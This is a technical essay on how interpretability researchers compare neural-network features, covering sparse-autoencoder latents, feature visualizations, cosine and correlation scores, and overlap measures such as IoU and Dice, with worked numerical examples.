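# Distance measures for comparing feature visualizations and activation patterns in neural networks

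## What is compared: features, activations and visualizations

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. They use the word *feature* for a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge or dog fur, and, more loosely, for the part of the network that carries that property. A distance measure takes two features and returns a number that is zero when they are identical and larger the more they differ. A similarity score instead increases the more alike they are.

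Some distance measures compare two vectors of weights, others compare two lists of responses, and others compare two images. So the kind of object to compare is chosen before the formula.

### Units, directions and latents

The simplest candidate for a feature is a *unit*, also called a neuron. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), whose method *DORA* compares units, treat a unit as a function that takes the whole network input and returns one number, its *activation*. This function includes every computation between the input and the unit, so a unit in a late layer can be a very complicated function of an image.

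Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position of an image, and "unit" in these networks usually means a channel, which is all the outputs of one filter. These outputs form a grid of numbers, called an *activation map*, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Taking the average or the maximum over the grid reduces it to a single number. Bykov and colleagues leave that choice to the purpose of the analysis. The average is higher when the pattern fills more of the image, while the maximum is the same whether the pattern occurs once or fifty times.

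The activations of all *n* units in a layer form a point in an *n*-dimensional *activation space* with one axis per unit. A *direction* is any vector in that space, so a single unit corresponds to the direction along its own axis and a weighted mixture of units to a direction between the axes. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that random directions in an image classifier often look meaningful, though less often than the axes do. They also found units that make poor features, such as one that responds to cats and foxes but also to car bodies. The usual explanation, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, is superposition: the network represents more features than it has units, so it gives each feature a direction that spans several units, and these directions are only nearly perpendicular.

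A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each image patch gives a vector $x$ of 768 activations, which the SAE expands into 8,192 coefficients $z$ and then maps back:

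$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalizes the reconstruction error and the average size of the coefficients. The second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero on any given patch.

Each dictionary entry is a *latent*, which *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) defines as a pair $(h_j, d_j)$. The function $h_j$ gives the latent's activation on each input. The decoder direction $d_j$, column $j$ of $W_{dec}$, is the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by that activation. Two latents can match in activation function but differ in direction, or the reverse. Some papers use "SAE feature" to mean only the direction.

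SAEs also vary in whether their latents can take negative values. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) leaves out the ReLU, which allows them, so a measure that assumes non-negative activations would need changing before it could be applied to its latents.

### Recording activations on a probe set

Nobody can compare two functions on every possible image. In practice one fixes a *probe set* of $N$ inputs, runs the network on each, and writes down the feature's activation every time. The resulting list is the feature's *activation pattern*:

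$$\mathbf{a}_i = (f_i(x_1), \dots, f_i(x_N))$$

Doing this for all $M$ units of a layer gives an $N \times M$ matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Flovik's matrix for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 512 columns. For text, each position in a document usually gives one activation, and Suvorikova and colleagues run both of the SAEs they compare over the same positions of the same documents. Some authors process the patterns further before comparing them. For example, Bykov and colleagues shift and rescale each pattern to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 so that a unit with large activations does not dominate. A zero then no longer means that the unit was inactive.

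Any quantity computed from an activation pattern depends on the probe set. Bykov and colleagues give an example from CLIP, a vision model whose training images are not public. Images optimized to activate one of its units show Star Wars imagery. ImageNet, the labelled photograph collection usually used in research, contains no such imagery, so the ImageNet pictures that most strongly activate the unit suggest a different concept. Two units that differ only in how they respond to images missing from ImageNet would have identical activation patterns on it.

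### Making a feature visualization

A *feature visualization* is an image optimized to strongly activate a chosen unit or direction. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others, who called it activation maximization. Unlike training, the procedure changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed.

1. Start from an image $x_0$ of random noise.
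2. Run the image through the network and read off the target activation $a(x_t)$.
3. Compute how the activation would change with each pixel, and move the image a small step that way: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \partial a / \partial x_t$.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, or until the activation passes a threshold.

In this basic form, the procedure mostly produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but that no human can interpret. Olah and colleagues use two remedies. The first is to parametrize the image differently. They adjust its Fourier coefficients (the strengths of the waves that add up to the image) instead of its pixels, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy, and they remove the correlation between colour channels. This changes the direction of steepest ascent, and therefore which images the procedure tends to reach.

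Their second remedy is to randomly transform the image before every step. They pad it by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding. A pattern that works only at one exact pixel alignment therefore gains little. They run 2,560 steps for each image.

The same method works for an SAE latent, since one can run the image through the network and then through the SAE's encoder. Flovik does this and subtracts penalties from the objective for large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report that maximization tends to fill the image with repeated patterns on modern architectures. In *VITAL*, they instead optimize the image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For language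 models, *ADAPT* (2026) optimizes a prompt instead of an image. Two visualizations made with different methods may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the features.

Visualizations of the same unit may also differ when they are made the same way. The activation, as a function of the image, has many local peaks, and the starting noise affects which one gradient ascent climbs. Bykov and colleagues therefore generate a set of images per unit from different starting points. It is less clear how much these images vary. Nguyen and colleagues write that different starting points often converge to similar results, and they treat the lack of variety as a problem to solve.

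*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) probably has the most useful results here, with some caveats. Bladon and Bent generated images for seven brain regions, rather than single units, in a model that predicts brain activity, using five random starts for each region. Judging by eye, they found that the layout changed between starts but the kind of content did not. Every image for the face region had facial parts, in different arrangements. One of those five images is a replacement, the clearest face the pipeline had produced, so the face results make the method look a little better than it is. Images for two neighbouring early visual regions were not always distinguishable. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would do badly on these images because it would register layout changes within one target and could miss the difference between two.

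Variation between starts can also be informative. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a related method with ten seeds per unit and examined the spread to see which transformations of a pattern leave the unit's activation unchanged. Olah and colleagues add a term to the objective that favors differences between the images in a batch. For one unit, a single optimized image suggested the top of a dog's head, while the varied batch suggested fur texture in general, and real images broadly confirmed that the unit responds to fur. The added term can also introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes.

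### The objects of comparison and what they require

Suvorikova and colleagues point out that whether two latents are the same feature depends on what one compares. The main options are these.

| Object | Form | What both features must share |
|---|---|---|
| Direction vector | $n$ numbers, one per unit of the layer | The same activation space |
| Activation pattern | $N$ numbers, one per probe input | The same probe set, in the same order |
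| Activation map | A grid of numbers for one image | The same image, with grids resized to match |
| Top-activating examples | A short list of real inputs | The same pool of inputs |
| Feature visualization | One or more optimized images | The same optimization recipe |
| Effect on the output | The change in output on each probe input | The same probe set and the same set of outputs |
| Whole layer | An $N \times M$ matrix | The same probe set; $M$ may differ |

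Only direction vectors need a common activation space to be compared. Suvorikova and colleagues compare decoder directions between SAEs trained at the same location in the same model, so the directions share a space. An angle between vectors from two separately trained networks is meaningless, even if both layers have 768 units, because the first unit of one has no particular relation to the first unit of the other. The remaining objects do not depend on the layer's coordinates, so they can be compared across networks.

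Activation maps also show where in an image a feature responds. Two features may respond to the same photograph, one to the face and the other to the background, and their activation patterns would not show this difference. Maps are routinely resized to match the image. For example, *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) enlarges each latent's 64 × 64 map to the image's 128 × 128 pixels.

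Top-activating examples are the easiest to inspect, but they depend heavily on how they are chosen. *D-Scope* (2026) takes the strongest patch from each image and keeps the strongest of those, so that one image cannot fill the list. Taking only the top image is risky. Bykov and colleagues found that the validation image that most activates ResNet-18's "Siberian husky" output belongs to the class "dogsled". Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that any hard cutoff is brittle, because many of the images it admits lie just above it. In their test on a two-dimensional toy distribution, a small change in target level shifted 1.3 to 2.2 times as much probability under a hard cutoff as under a smooth reweighting. The size of the effect on real images is an open question. Optimized images avoid the cutoff but, as Zhou and colleagues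 note, may look like nothing in the natural world.

A feature's effects on the output show what it does, rather than what activates it. Suvorikova and colleagues subtract a latent's contribution $h_j(x)d_j$ from the layer's activation, run the rest of the model, and record how the output changes. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead activates a visual feature while the model processes a blank white image, and has the attached language model describe what it is given. The blank image supplies no content for the description.

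Comparing whole layers is coarser, but it is useful when nobody knows which unit in one network should correspond to which in another. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) plots maps of one layer across training runs that differ only in their random seed. The maps diverge early in training and stay different. This comparison is qualitative, and a whole-layer measure would quantify the divergence.

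### A running example

The following sections apply their measures to three features, A, B and C, with activations on a probe set of six inputs. The numbers are invented and small enough to work through by hand.

| Feature | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

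Features A and B are active on the same two inputs, but with their activation strengths swapped, so B's strongest input is input 1 and A's is input 2. C overlaps with A only on input 2, which is also C's strongest input. A therefore matches B if we compare which inputs activate each feature, but matches C if we compare only each feature's top input.

### What people use the comparisons for

Comparing features can reveal duplicates, since an SAE may split a single property across several latents. Anyone who counts or labels latents needs to know which ones belong together. *NeuronEye* (2026) goes further by grouping sparse visual neurons into concept-level clusters, then raising the activation of the clusters relevant to a question about the image.

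Another use is to test whether two training runs learned the same features. The result can depend a lot on dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 91.8% of SAE directions across seeds in a dictionary of 512 and 54.5% in one of 32,768.

Distances also help to spot units that have learned unintended features. Bykov and colleagues found that the "broom" and "safe" outputs of ResNet-18 were unexpectedly close, though the two objects look nothing alike. The images that activated both outputs had watermarks in common. The researchers also look for units that lie far from all the others in their layer. Some of these represent unusual but legitimate concepts, so a large distance is a reason to inspect a unit by hand before calling it faulty.

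## Comparing directions and activation patterns: cosine similarity and correlation

A direction vector and an activation pattern are both lists of numbers, so the same scores work for either, usually cosine similarity, Pearson correlation or Spearman correlation. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the numbers. Pearson correlation also ignores their average, and Spearman correlation uses only their rank order.

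### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For activation patterns, the dot product in the numerator is a sum over probe inputs, and an input contributes only if both features are active on it.

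In the running example, each of the three patterns has length 5, since √(9 + 16) = 5. A and B have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A and C overlap only on input 2, so theirs is 16/25 = 0.64. For B and C, it is 12/25 = 0.48. By this measure, A is much closer to B than to C.

Multiplying either vector by a positive constant or rotating both vectors together leaves the cosine unchanged. The cosine between two directions is therefore the same in any set of perpendicular, equally scaled axes. Adding a constant to every component does change it. If every activation in the example were higher by 10, the cosine of A and C would rise from 0.64 to 0.99, because the added 10 would dominate both patterns.

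### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson correlation removes this sensitivity to constants. It subtracts each pattern's own mean and then takes the cosine:

$$r(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \cos(\mathbf{a} - \bar{a},\; \mathbf{b} - \bar{b})$$

All three example patterns have mean 7/6, and their correlations over the six inputs are 0.94 for A and B, 0.47 for A and C, and 0.23 for B and C. The order is the same as before, but the gaps are wider. Pearson correlation makes less sense for direction vectors because it would subtract the mean over the layer's units, which makes the result depend on the choice of axes.

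Spearman correlation replaces each activation with its rank within the pattern, gives tied values their average rank, and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Pattern A becomes (5, 6, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5). The correlations for the three pairs are 0.92, 0.50 and 0.22. Strictly increasing transformations of the activations do not change these values.

Bykov and colleagues note that outliers can strongly affect Pearson correlation, while Spearman correlation is robust to them. In the example, if A's activation on input 2 were 40 instead of 4, the cosine of A and B would fall to 0.66 and that of A and C would rise to 0.80, so C would replace B as A's nearest neighbour. The same would happen with Pearson correlation (0.55 for B and 0.74 for C). The Spearman correlations would stay at 0.92 and 0.50, because input 2 already gave A its highest activation.

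A milder option is to take logarithms before correlating, which Leydesdorff (2005) mentions for citation counts in *Similarity Measures, Author Cocitation Analysis, and Information Theory*. With log(1 + activation) as the input, the altered A correlates at 0.82 with B and 0.59 with C, so B is again closer to A.

### How silent inputs change a correlation

Pearson correlation subtracts each feature's mean activation over the whole probe set, including inputs on which neither feature responds. Adding more such inputs lowers both means and so changes the correlation, but it doesn't change the cosine similarity, because the zeros add nothing to the dot product or the norms.

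Researchers who map citation patterns argued about this in the 2000s, since the records they compare are also mostly zeros. As Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, recount, critics of Pearson correlation objected that shared zeros ought to make two records more alike but could lower their correlation. A defender answered that the choice hardly mattered in practice. Egghe and Leydesdorff then derived the exact relation for non-negative data:

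$$r = \frac{n \cos - \, ab}{\sqrt{(n - a^2)(n - b^2)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *a* is the sum of the first pattern divided by its Euclidean length, and *b* is the same for the second. One can read $a^2$ as an effective number of active inputs, since it equals *k* for a pattern with *k* equal activations and is smaller if they are uneven. For A, B and C it is (7/5)² = 1.96. As *n* grows with the active inputs fixed, *ab*, $a^2$ and $b^2$ become negligible compared with *n*, and the correlation approaches the cosine similarity.

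| Score | Inputs in the probe set | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Any number from 3 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Pearson | 3 | 0.88 | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Pearson | 6 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Pearson | 12 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Pearson | 60 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Spearman | 6 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Spearman | 600 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B and C look like opposites with the first three inputs but moderately similar with 60, although the features have not changed. The critics were also right that shared zeros can lower a correlation. The patterns (1, 2) and (10, 11) have a correlation of 1. Adding one shared zero lowers it to 0.90, and adding more raises it towards the patterns' cosine similarity, 0.96.

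Spearman correlation, by contrast, almost ignores differences in strength among the active inputs. Nearly all of the 600 inputs are tied at zero, and the few active ones all rank near the top. A and B therefore have a correlation of 1.00, and C is equally far from both. For sparse features, Spearman correlation roughly measures whether two features are active on the same inputs.

The choice between cosine and Pearson therefore matters most for features that are active often. If two features each have an effective number of active inputs equal to a share *p* of the probe set, the formula reduces to r = (cos − p)/(1 − p). At *p* = 0.001 the two scores hardly differ, but at *p* = 0.5 a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of zero. The cosine of uncorrelated features is *ab/n*, which varies from pair to pair. In Egghe and Leydesdorff's data on how often 279 papers cited 24 authors, this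 value lay between 0.07 and 0.22.

Suvorikova and colleagues report both scores for the same SAEs, which they trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. They paired the latents of different training runs one to one to maximize the average similarity, which was about 0.57 for the cosine of activations and 0.48 for Pearson correlation. These SAEs have 64 latents, of which 16 are active at each text position, so *p* is up to about a quarter and the formula predicts a gap of about this size. I expect a much smaller gap in a large dictionary with rarely active latents.

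### Three cosines for one pair of latents

An SAE latent has an activation function *h*, a decoder direction *d*, and an effect on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues define a cosine similarity for each.

- **Decoder similarity** is the cosine between the two directions, $\langle d_j, d_k \rangle$ when both have length 1.
- **Activation similarity** is the cosine between the two activation functions, with no centering: $\rho = E[h_j h_k] / \sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}$, where $E$ is the average over inputs.
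- **Causal similarity** is the cosine between the changes in output when one removes each latent's contribution. The change for latent *j* on input *x* is $e_j(x) = F(a(x) - h_j(x)d_j) - F(a(x))$, where $a(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and *F* is the rest of the model. The dot products $\langle e_j, e_k \rangle$ and the squared lengths are averages over inputs, as in activation similarity.

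The first two can disagree completely, even if both latents belong to an SAE that reconstructs the layer perfectly. Here is a version of their proof with four inputs and a two-unit layer.

| Layer activations on the four inputs | $h_j$ | $h_k$ | $d_j$ and $d_k$ | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), (4,0) | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 4 | (1,0) and (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
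| (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (1,0) and (0,1) | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, one latent fires on weak occurrences of a property and the other on strong ones. In the second, the two latents always fire together, and each contributes half of the vector. In both rows, $h_j d_j + h_k d_k$ exactly equals the layer's activation.

Both rows are possible in principle, but that doesn't show that they occur in trained SAEs. The second looks unlikely because a single latent along (1,1) would produce the same output with a smaller total activation, which the usual sparsity penalty favors. But milder versions of both rows match known SAE behaviour.

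The milder version of the first row is *splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Suppose a parent latent with activations (1, 2, 3, 4) splits into the two latents of the first row. Both children keep the parent's direction, so their decoder similarity to it is 1, but their activation similarities to it are 0.41 and 0.91. In general, a child's activation similarity to its parent is the square root of its share of the parent's summed squared activations. A matching rule with a threshold of 0.7 on activation similarity would match only the child at 0.91.

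*Absorption* is the other case. A latent for a specific property, such as one particular word, fires in place of a more general latent wherever both would otherwise fire. Suppose the general latent's activation is always twice the specific one's on those inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues model absorption by merging the two contributions into one latent, which fires exactly where the specific latent used to fire, so the activation similarity of the old and new latents is 1. But the new latent's direction is tilted towards the general property, so the decoder similarity is only 1/√5, or 0.45. The tilt lowers the sparsity penalty here, because where the specific activation is 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 3 and the merged one has 2.24.

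The measurements on TinyStories-1M suggest that the choice of similarity measure matters in practice. When Suvorikova and colleagues looked for each latent's nearest neighbour in another training run, about 1% of latents had one with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. By activation similarity, 29% did on stories about family and 31% on stories about animals. Depending on the measure, one could therefore report that the runs share almost none of their latents or nearly a third of them. The model is tiny, and I would not expect the same percentages elsewhere, but a claim about shared features is hard to interpret unless readers know which kind of cosine similarity was used and, for activation similarity, on which text.

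### How the causal cosine depends on the other two

Causal similarity has a simple relation to the other quantities if removing a latent changes the output in proportion to its activation. Let *J* be the Jacobian of *F*, the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each output per small change in each unit. To first order, removing latent *j* changes the output by $-h_j(x)\,J d_j$. If *J* is the same for every input, then $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$ are fixed vectors, and one can take them out of the averages over inputs. The averages that remain are those of activation similarity, so

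$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho \cdot \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k)$$

The second factor is also a cosine between decoder directions, but computed after the rest of the model has transformed them. It lies between −1 and 1, so the magnitude of the causal similarity cannot exceed the activation similarity. Under these assumptions, two latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, even if they push the output in exactly the same way.

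The transformation can change the decoder cosine a great deal. Suppose two latents have the activation patterns of A and B, so that ρ = 0.96, and directions proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which give a decoder similarity of 0.98. If the rest of the model depends only on the second unit, the transformed directions are opposite and the causal similarity is −0.96. Removing one latent then raises the output and removing the other lowers it, even though the two are near-duplicates by both activation correlation and decoder similarity. If the directions are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the rest of the model depends only on the sum of the two units, the decoder similarity is 0 and the causal similarity is 0.96.

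The formula is exact when *F* is linear apart from a constant, as it is for a final layer that feeds straight into a linear readout. In an earlier layer, the Jacobian changes from input to input because the effect of later nonlinearities depends on what else is active, so the two factors no longer separate. Suvorikova and colleagues still get an upper bound, but it is a version of activation similarity that weights each input by how strongly both directions affect the output there.

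The first-order step is a separate assumption, and it can fail for latents with large activations because removing them changes the layer's activations a lot. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error using the largest curvature of *F* anywhere along the path of the removal. Checking the curvature only at the starting point isn't enough. For example, F(z) = z + Kz³ has slope 1 and no curvature at zero, so if removing a latent moves z from 0 to −1, the linear estimate of the change in F is −1. The true change is −1 − K, and K can be arbitrarily large. When in doubt, it is safer to compute the causal cosine directly by removing each latent and running the model, although this takes much more computation than comparing vectors.

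### Signs, shared components and the size of a typical cosine

Latents that pass through a ReLU have no negative activations, so the cosine similarity between their activations runs from 0 to 1 and cannot show opposition. Pearson correlation can be negative, but only slightly for rare features. Two equally strong features that are each active on 1% of inputs, but never on the same input, have a correlation of −0.01, so a value near zero doesn't distinguish features that exclude each other from unrelated ones.

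In an SAE without the ReLU, such as Flovik's, a latent's sign is partly arbitrary. Flipping the signs of both its activation *h* and its decoder direction *d* leaves the contribution *hd* unchanged but turns decoder and activation similarities of 1 into −1. Taking absolute values fixes this, but it would be a mistake for ReLU latents, where opposite decoder directions push the layer in opposite ways. Causal similarity avoids the problem because it uses only the product *hd*.

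A component that all vectors share can also inflate cosines. Suppose the mean activation vector of a layer is (10, 0, 0) and two inputs give (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.99, but it drops to 0 after subtracting the mean. Subtraction does not help if one coordinate is large and varies between vectors. For example, (10, 3, 4) and (−10, 3, 4) agree on two of three coordinates but have a cosine of −0.6. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, cites Ethayarajh's finding that dominant directions of this kind strongly influence cosines in language models. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reduces this influence, but it also gives unimportant coordinates as much weight as important ones.

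Whether a cosine between two directions counts as high depends on the number of dimensions. In *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, an experiment on image classifiers, Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021) warn that average cosines fall as the dimension rises, so they compare only layers of equal size. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 dimensions and 0.04 for 768. The directions in a dictionary also cannot all be perpendicular if there are more of them than dimensions. By a bound that Suvorikova and colleagues use, 8,192 directions in 768 dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.034. A decoder cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance in a layer with 768 dimensions but unremarkable in a layer with 10.

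### Features with few active inputs

The activation scores are least reliable for rare features. A feature that fires on one input in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not firing at all on a random probe set of 10,000, which makes its cosine 0/0. If it fires once, its cosines all depend on that one input. A feature active only on input 2 of the running example would have a cosine of 0.8 with A, 0.6 with B and 0.8 with C, even though it fires together with each of them only once.

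Standard error bars may not reveal the problem. Suvorikova and colleagues simulated a population in which one document in 200 was of a rare type with a large effect on the results. They drew 200 samples of 64 documents each and computed 95% confidence intervals for quantities based on activation similarity. The rare type was missing from 145 samples, and in all of these the intervals failed to jointly cover the true values. Resampling the same documents could not correct this, because they included none of the rare type. Joint coverage rose from 27.5% with 64 documents to 93.5% with 4,096.

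Decoder similarity needs no probe set, so it avoids this error, although an SAE also learns a rare latent's direction from few examples. A sensible precaution is to report, with every activation score, the number of inputs on which both features are active, and to collect more inputs for pairs where that number is small.

### Arbitrary scaling of the axes

The most general objection to cosines between learned vectors is that training may not determine them. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender models that give every user and every item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from their dot product. If any coordinate of every user vector is multiplied by 3 and the same coordinate of every item vector is divided by 3, the predictions stay the same but the cosines between items change. The item vectors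 (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0. Dividing their second coordinates by 3 raises the cosine to 0.8, and multiplying them by 3 instead lowers it to −0.8.

This freedom to rescale depends on the penalty used in training. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, all rescaled solutions are equally good. In one special case, Steck and colleagues could choose a scaling that made every item perfectly dissimilar to every other. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as ordinary weight decay does, the cosines are unique, though Steck and colleagues caution that they needn't be the most meaningful ones. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, three reasonable scalings of the same trained model gave visibly different maps of item similarity.

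Replying in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, a rescaling would generally break that constraint, so the scaling is no longer arbitrary. Normalizing the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their angles. Steck and colleagues had also suggested training for cosine similarity as one remedy, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bouhsine's argument covers models such as CLIP, which normalize their output vectors inside the training loss, but not most hidden layers. SAE decoder directions usually have length 1, but this constraint does not determine how the underlying network scaled the layer's axes.

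Cain extends the argument to those layers. If the next step is linear with weights *W*, replacing the activation *h* with *Dh* and the weights with $WD^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix *D*, leaves the output unchanged. When Cain did this to a small network trained on handwritten digits, all predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two inputs' activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a small image classifier, the average change was 0.05. In both networks, each input kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

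These changes depend on the matrix Cain inserted, so they don't measure how much cosines vary between real training runs. The freedom is also narrower in an ordinary network with a ReLU in each layer, where generally only reordering the units and rescaling them by positive amounts leaves the function unchanged. But rescaling is enough to produce the effect Steck and colleagues describe. Within a single trained network, the decoder cosine of two latents still has a definite, repeatable value, but applying a threshold such as 0.7 from one network to another is harder to justify.

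One response is to fix the scaling by convention. Cain discusses whitening, which transforms the layer's activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Cosines computed after whitening are the same for any initial *D*, but they depend on the probe set used to estimate the variances. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary, which may contain mostly noise.

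Another option is to choose a scaling that suits the question. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) studied why neurons in a macaque's brain that prefer images of bodies also respond to some objects. They represented each image by the activations of an image classifier and weighted every coordinate by how much it helped to predict the recorded neuron's response. They then used the cosine similarity of the weighted vectors to find the body image most similar to a given object in the features relevant to that neuron.

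The transformed decoder cosine from the causal formula has a similar advantage. When *D* changes the coordinates of the layer, a direction *d* becomes *Dd* and the Jacobian becomes $JD^{-1}$, so *Jd* does not change. The cosine therefore does not depend on the scaling of the hidden layer, though researchers must still choose which output to measure. For example, changes in a language model's raw scores for the next word can give a different cosine from changes in the probabilities.

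## Comparing where features activate: overlap scores and divergences

Cosine similarity and correlation compare how strongly two features respond to each input. The simplest way to compare only where they respond is to reduce each feature to a set of inputs, or of positions in an image, and measure how much the two sets overlap. Another option is to keep the strengths but express them as shares of the feature's total activation, which turns the activation pattern into a probability distribution.

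### Intersection over union and Dice

The usual overlap score is *intersection over union* (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index. It divides the number of elements in both sets by the number in at least one of them. The *Dice* coefficient divides the number in both by the average size of the two sets:

$$\text{IoU}(S, T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}, \qquad \text{Dice}(S, T) = \frac{2\,|S \cap T|}{|S| + |T|}$$

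Both scores are 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. In the running example, A and B are active on inputs 1 and 2, and C is active on inputs 2 and 3. A and B therefore have an IoU of 1. When C is compared with either A or B, the two features share one of the three inputs on which at least one is active, which gives an IoU of 1/3 and a Dice coefficient of 1/2. Because the sets leave out activation strengths, A and B are identical even though their strengths are swapped, and C is equally far from both even though its cosine similarity with A is higher.

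The result depends on what counts as active. With a threshold of 3.5 instead of 0, A and C are both active only on input 2, and B only on input 1. The IoU is then 1 for A and C and 0 for A and B. IoU can also compare lists of top-activating examples, and keeping only each feature's strongest input gives the same reversal.

Dice equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank pairs of features in the same order. However, average IoU and average Dice can rank methods differently. Suppose one method finds two pairs of features with IoUs of 1 and 0, and another finds two pairs with IoUs of 0.5 and 0.45. The first method has the higher average IoU (0.50 against 0.475), but the second has the higher average Dice coefficient (0.64 against 0.50).

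A related score is the share of one feature's active inputs on which the other is also active. It is a poor measure of similarity because it does not penalize the other feature for being active on many more inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on pictures of pets, with a probe set of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every picture that activates the unit shows both a pet and an animal, so the labels "pet" and "animal" both score 1, while the IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". Measuring the share in the other direction does not penalize labels that are too narrow, so "dog" scores as well as "pet".

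Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for scores that compare a unit with a labelled concept. One test deletes half of the concept's labels at random and the other adds incorrect ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores, only IoU, the F1 score (the same formula as Dice), cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests, which are only a minimum requirement for a good score.

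The one-sided share is still useful for finding features that are special cases of others. In the earlier example of splitting, a parent latent is active on four inputs, and each of its two children is active on two of them. Each child has an IoU of 0.5 with the parent, but two features that only partly overlap could have the same score. The one-sided shares distinguish these cases because the parent is active on every input where the child is active, while the child is active on only half of the parent's inputs.

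### The overlap of two random lists

An overlap score is hard to read without knowing what unrelated features would get. Suppose two features each have a list of their top *k* examples from a pool of *N* inputs, and the lists are independent random draws. Each of the *k* inputs on the first list has a probability of *k/N* of being on the second, so the expected number of shared inputs is $k^2/N$. Because both lists have *k* entries, the Dice coefficient is the number shared divided by *k*, and its expected value is exactly *k/N*. The union has 2*k* entries minus the shared ones, so the IoU is approximately

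$$\frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N - k}$$

This formula gives the ratio of two expected values, which differs slightly from the expected ratio. The difference is negligible when *N* is much larger than *k*, but not in the running example, where each list contains two of six inputs. There the formula gives 0.20, while the exact average is 0.24. The IoU of 1/3 between A and C is therefore barely above chance, and 60% of random pairs of lists would score at least as high.

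In a realistic case, with the top 20 of 50,000 images, two random lists share 0.008 images on average. A single shared image then looks like strong evidence that two given features are similar, but it is much weaker evidence if the pair was found by searching. In a dictionary of 8,192 latents, about 65 other latents would share at least one image with a given latent by chance. The expected number is about 0.24 for two or more shared images and 0.0005 for three or more.

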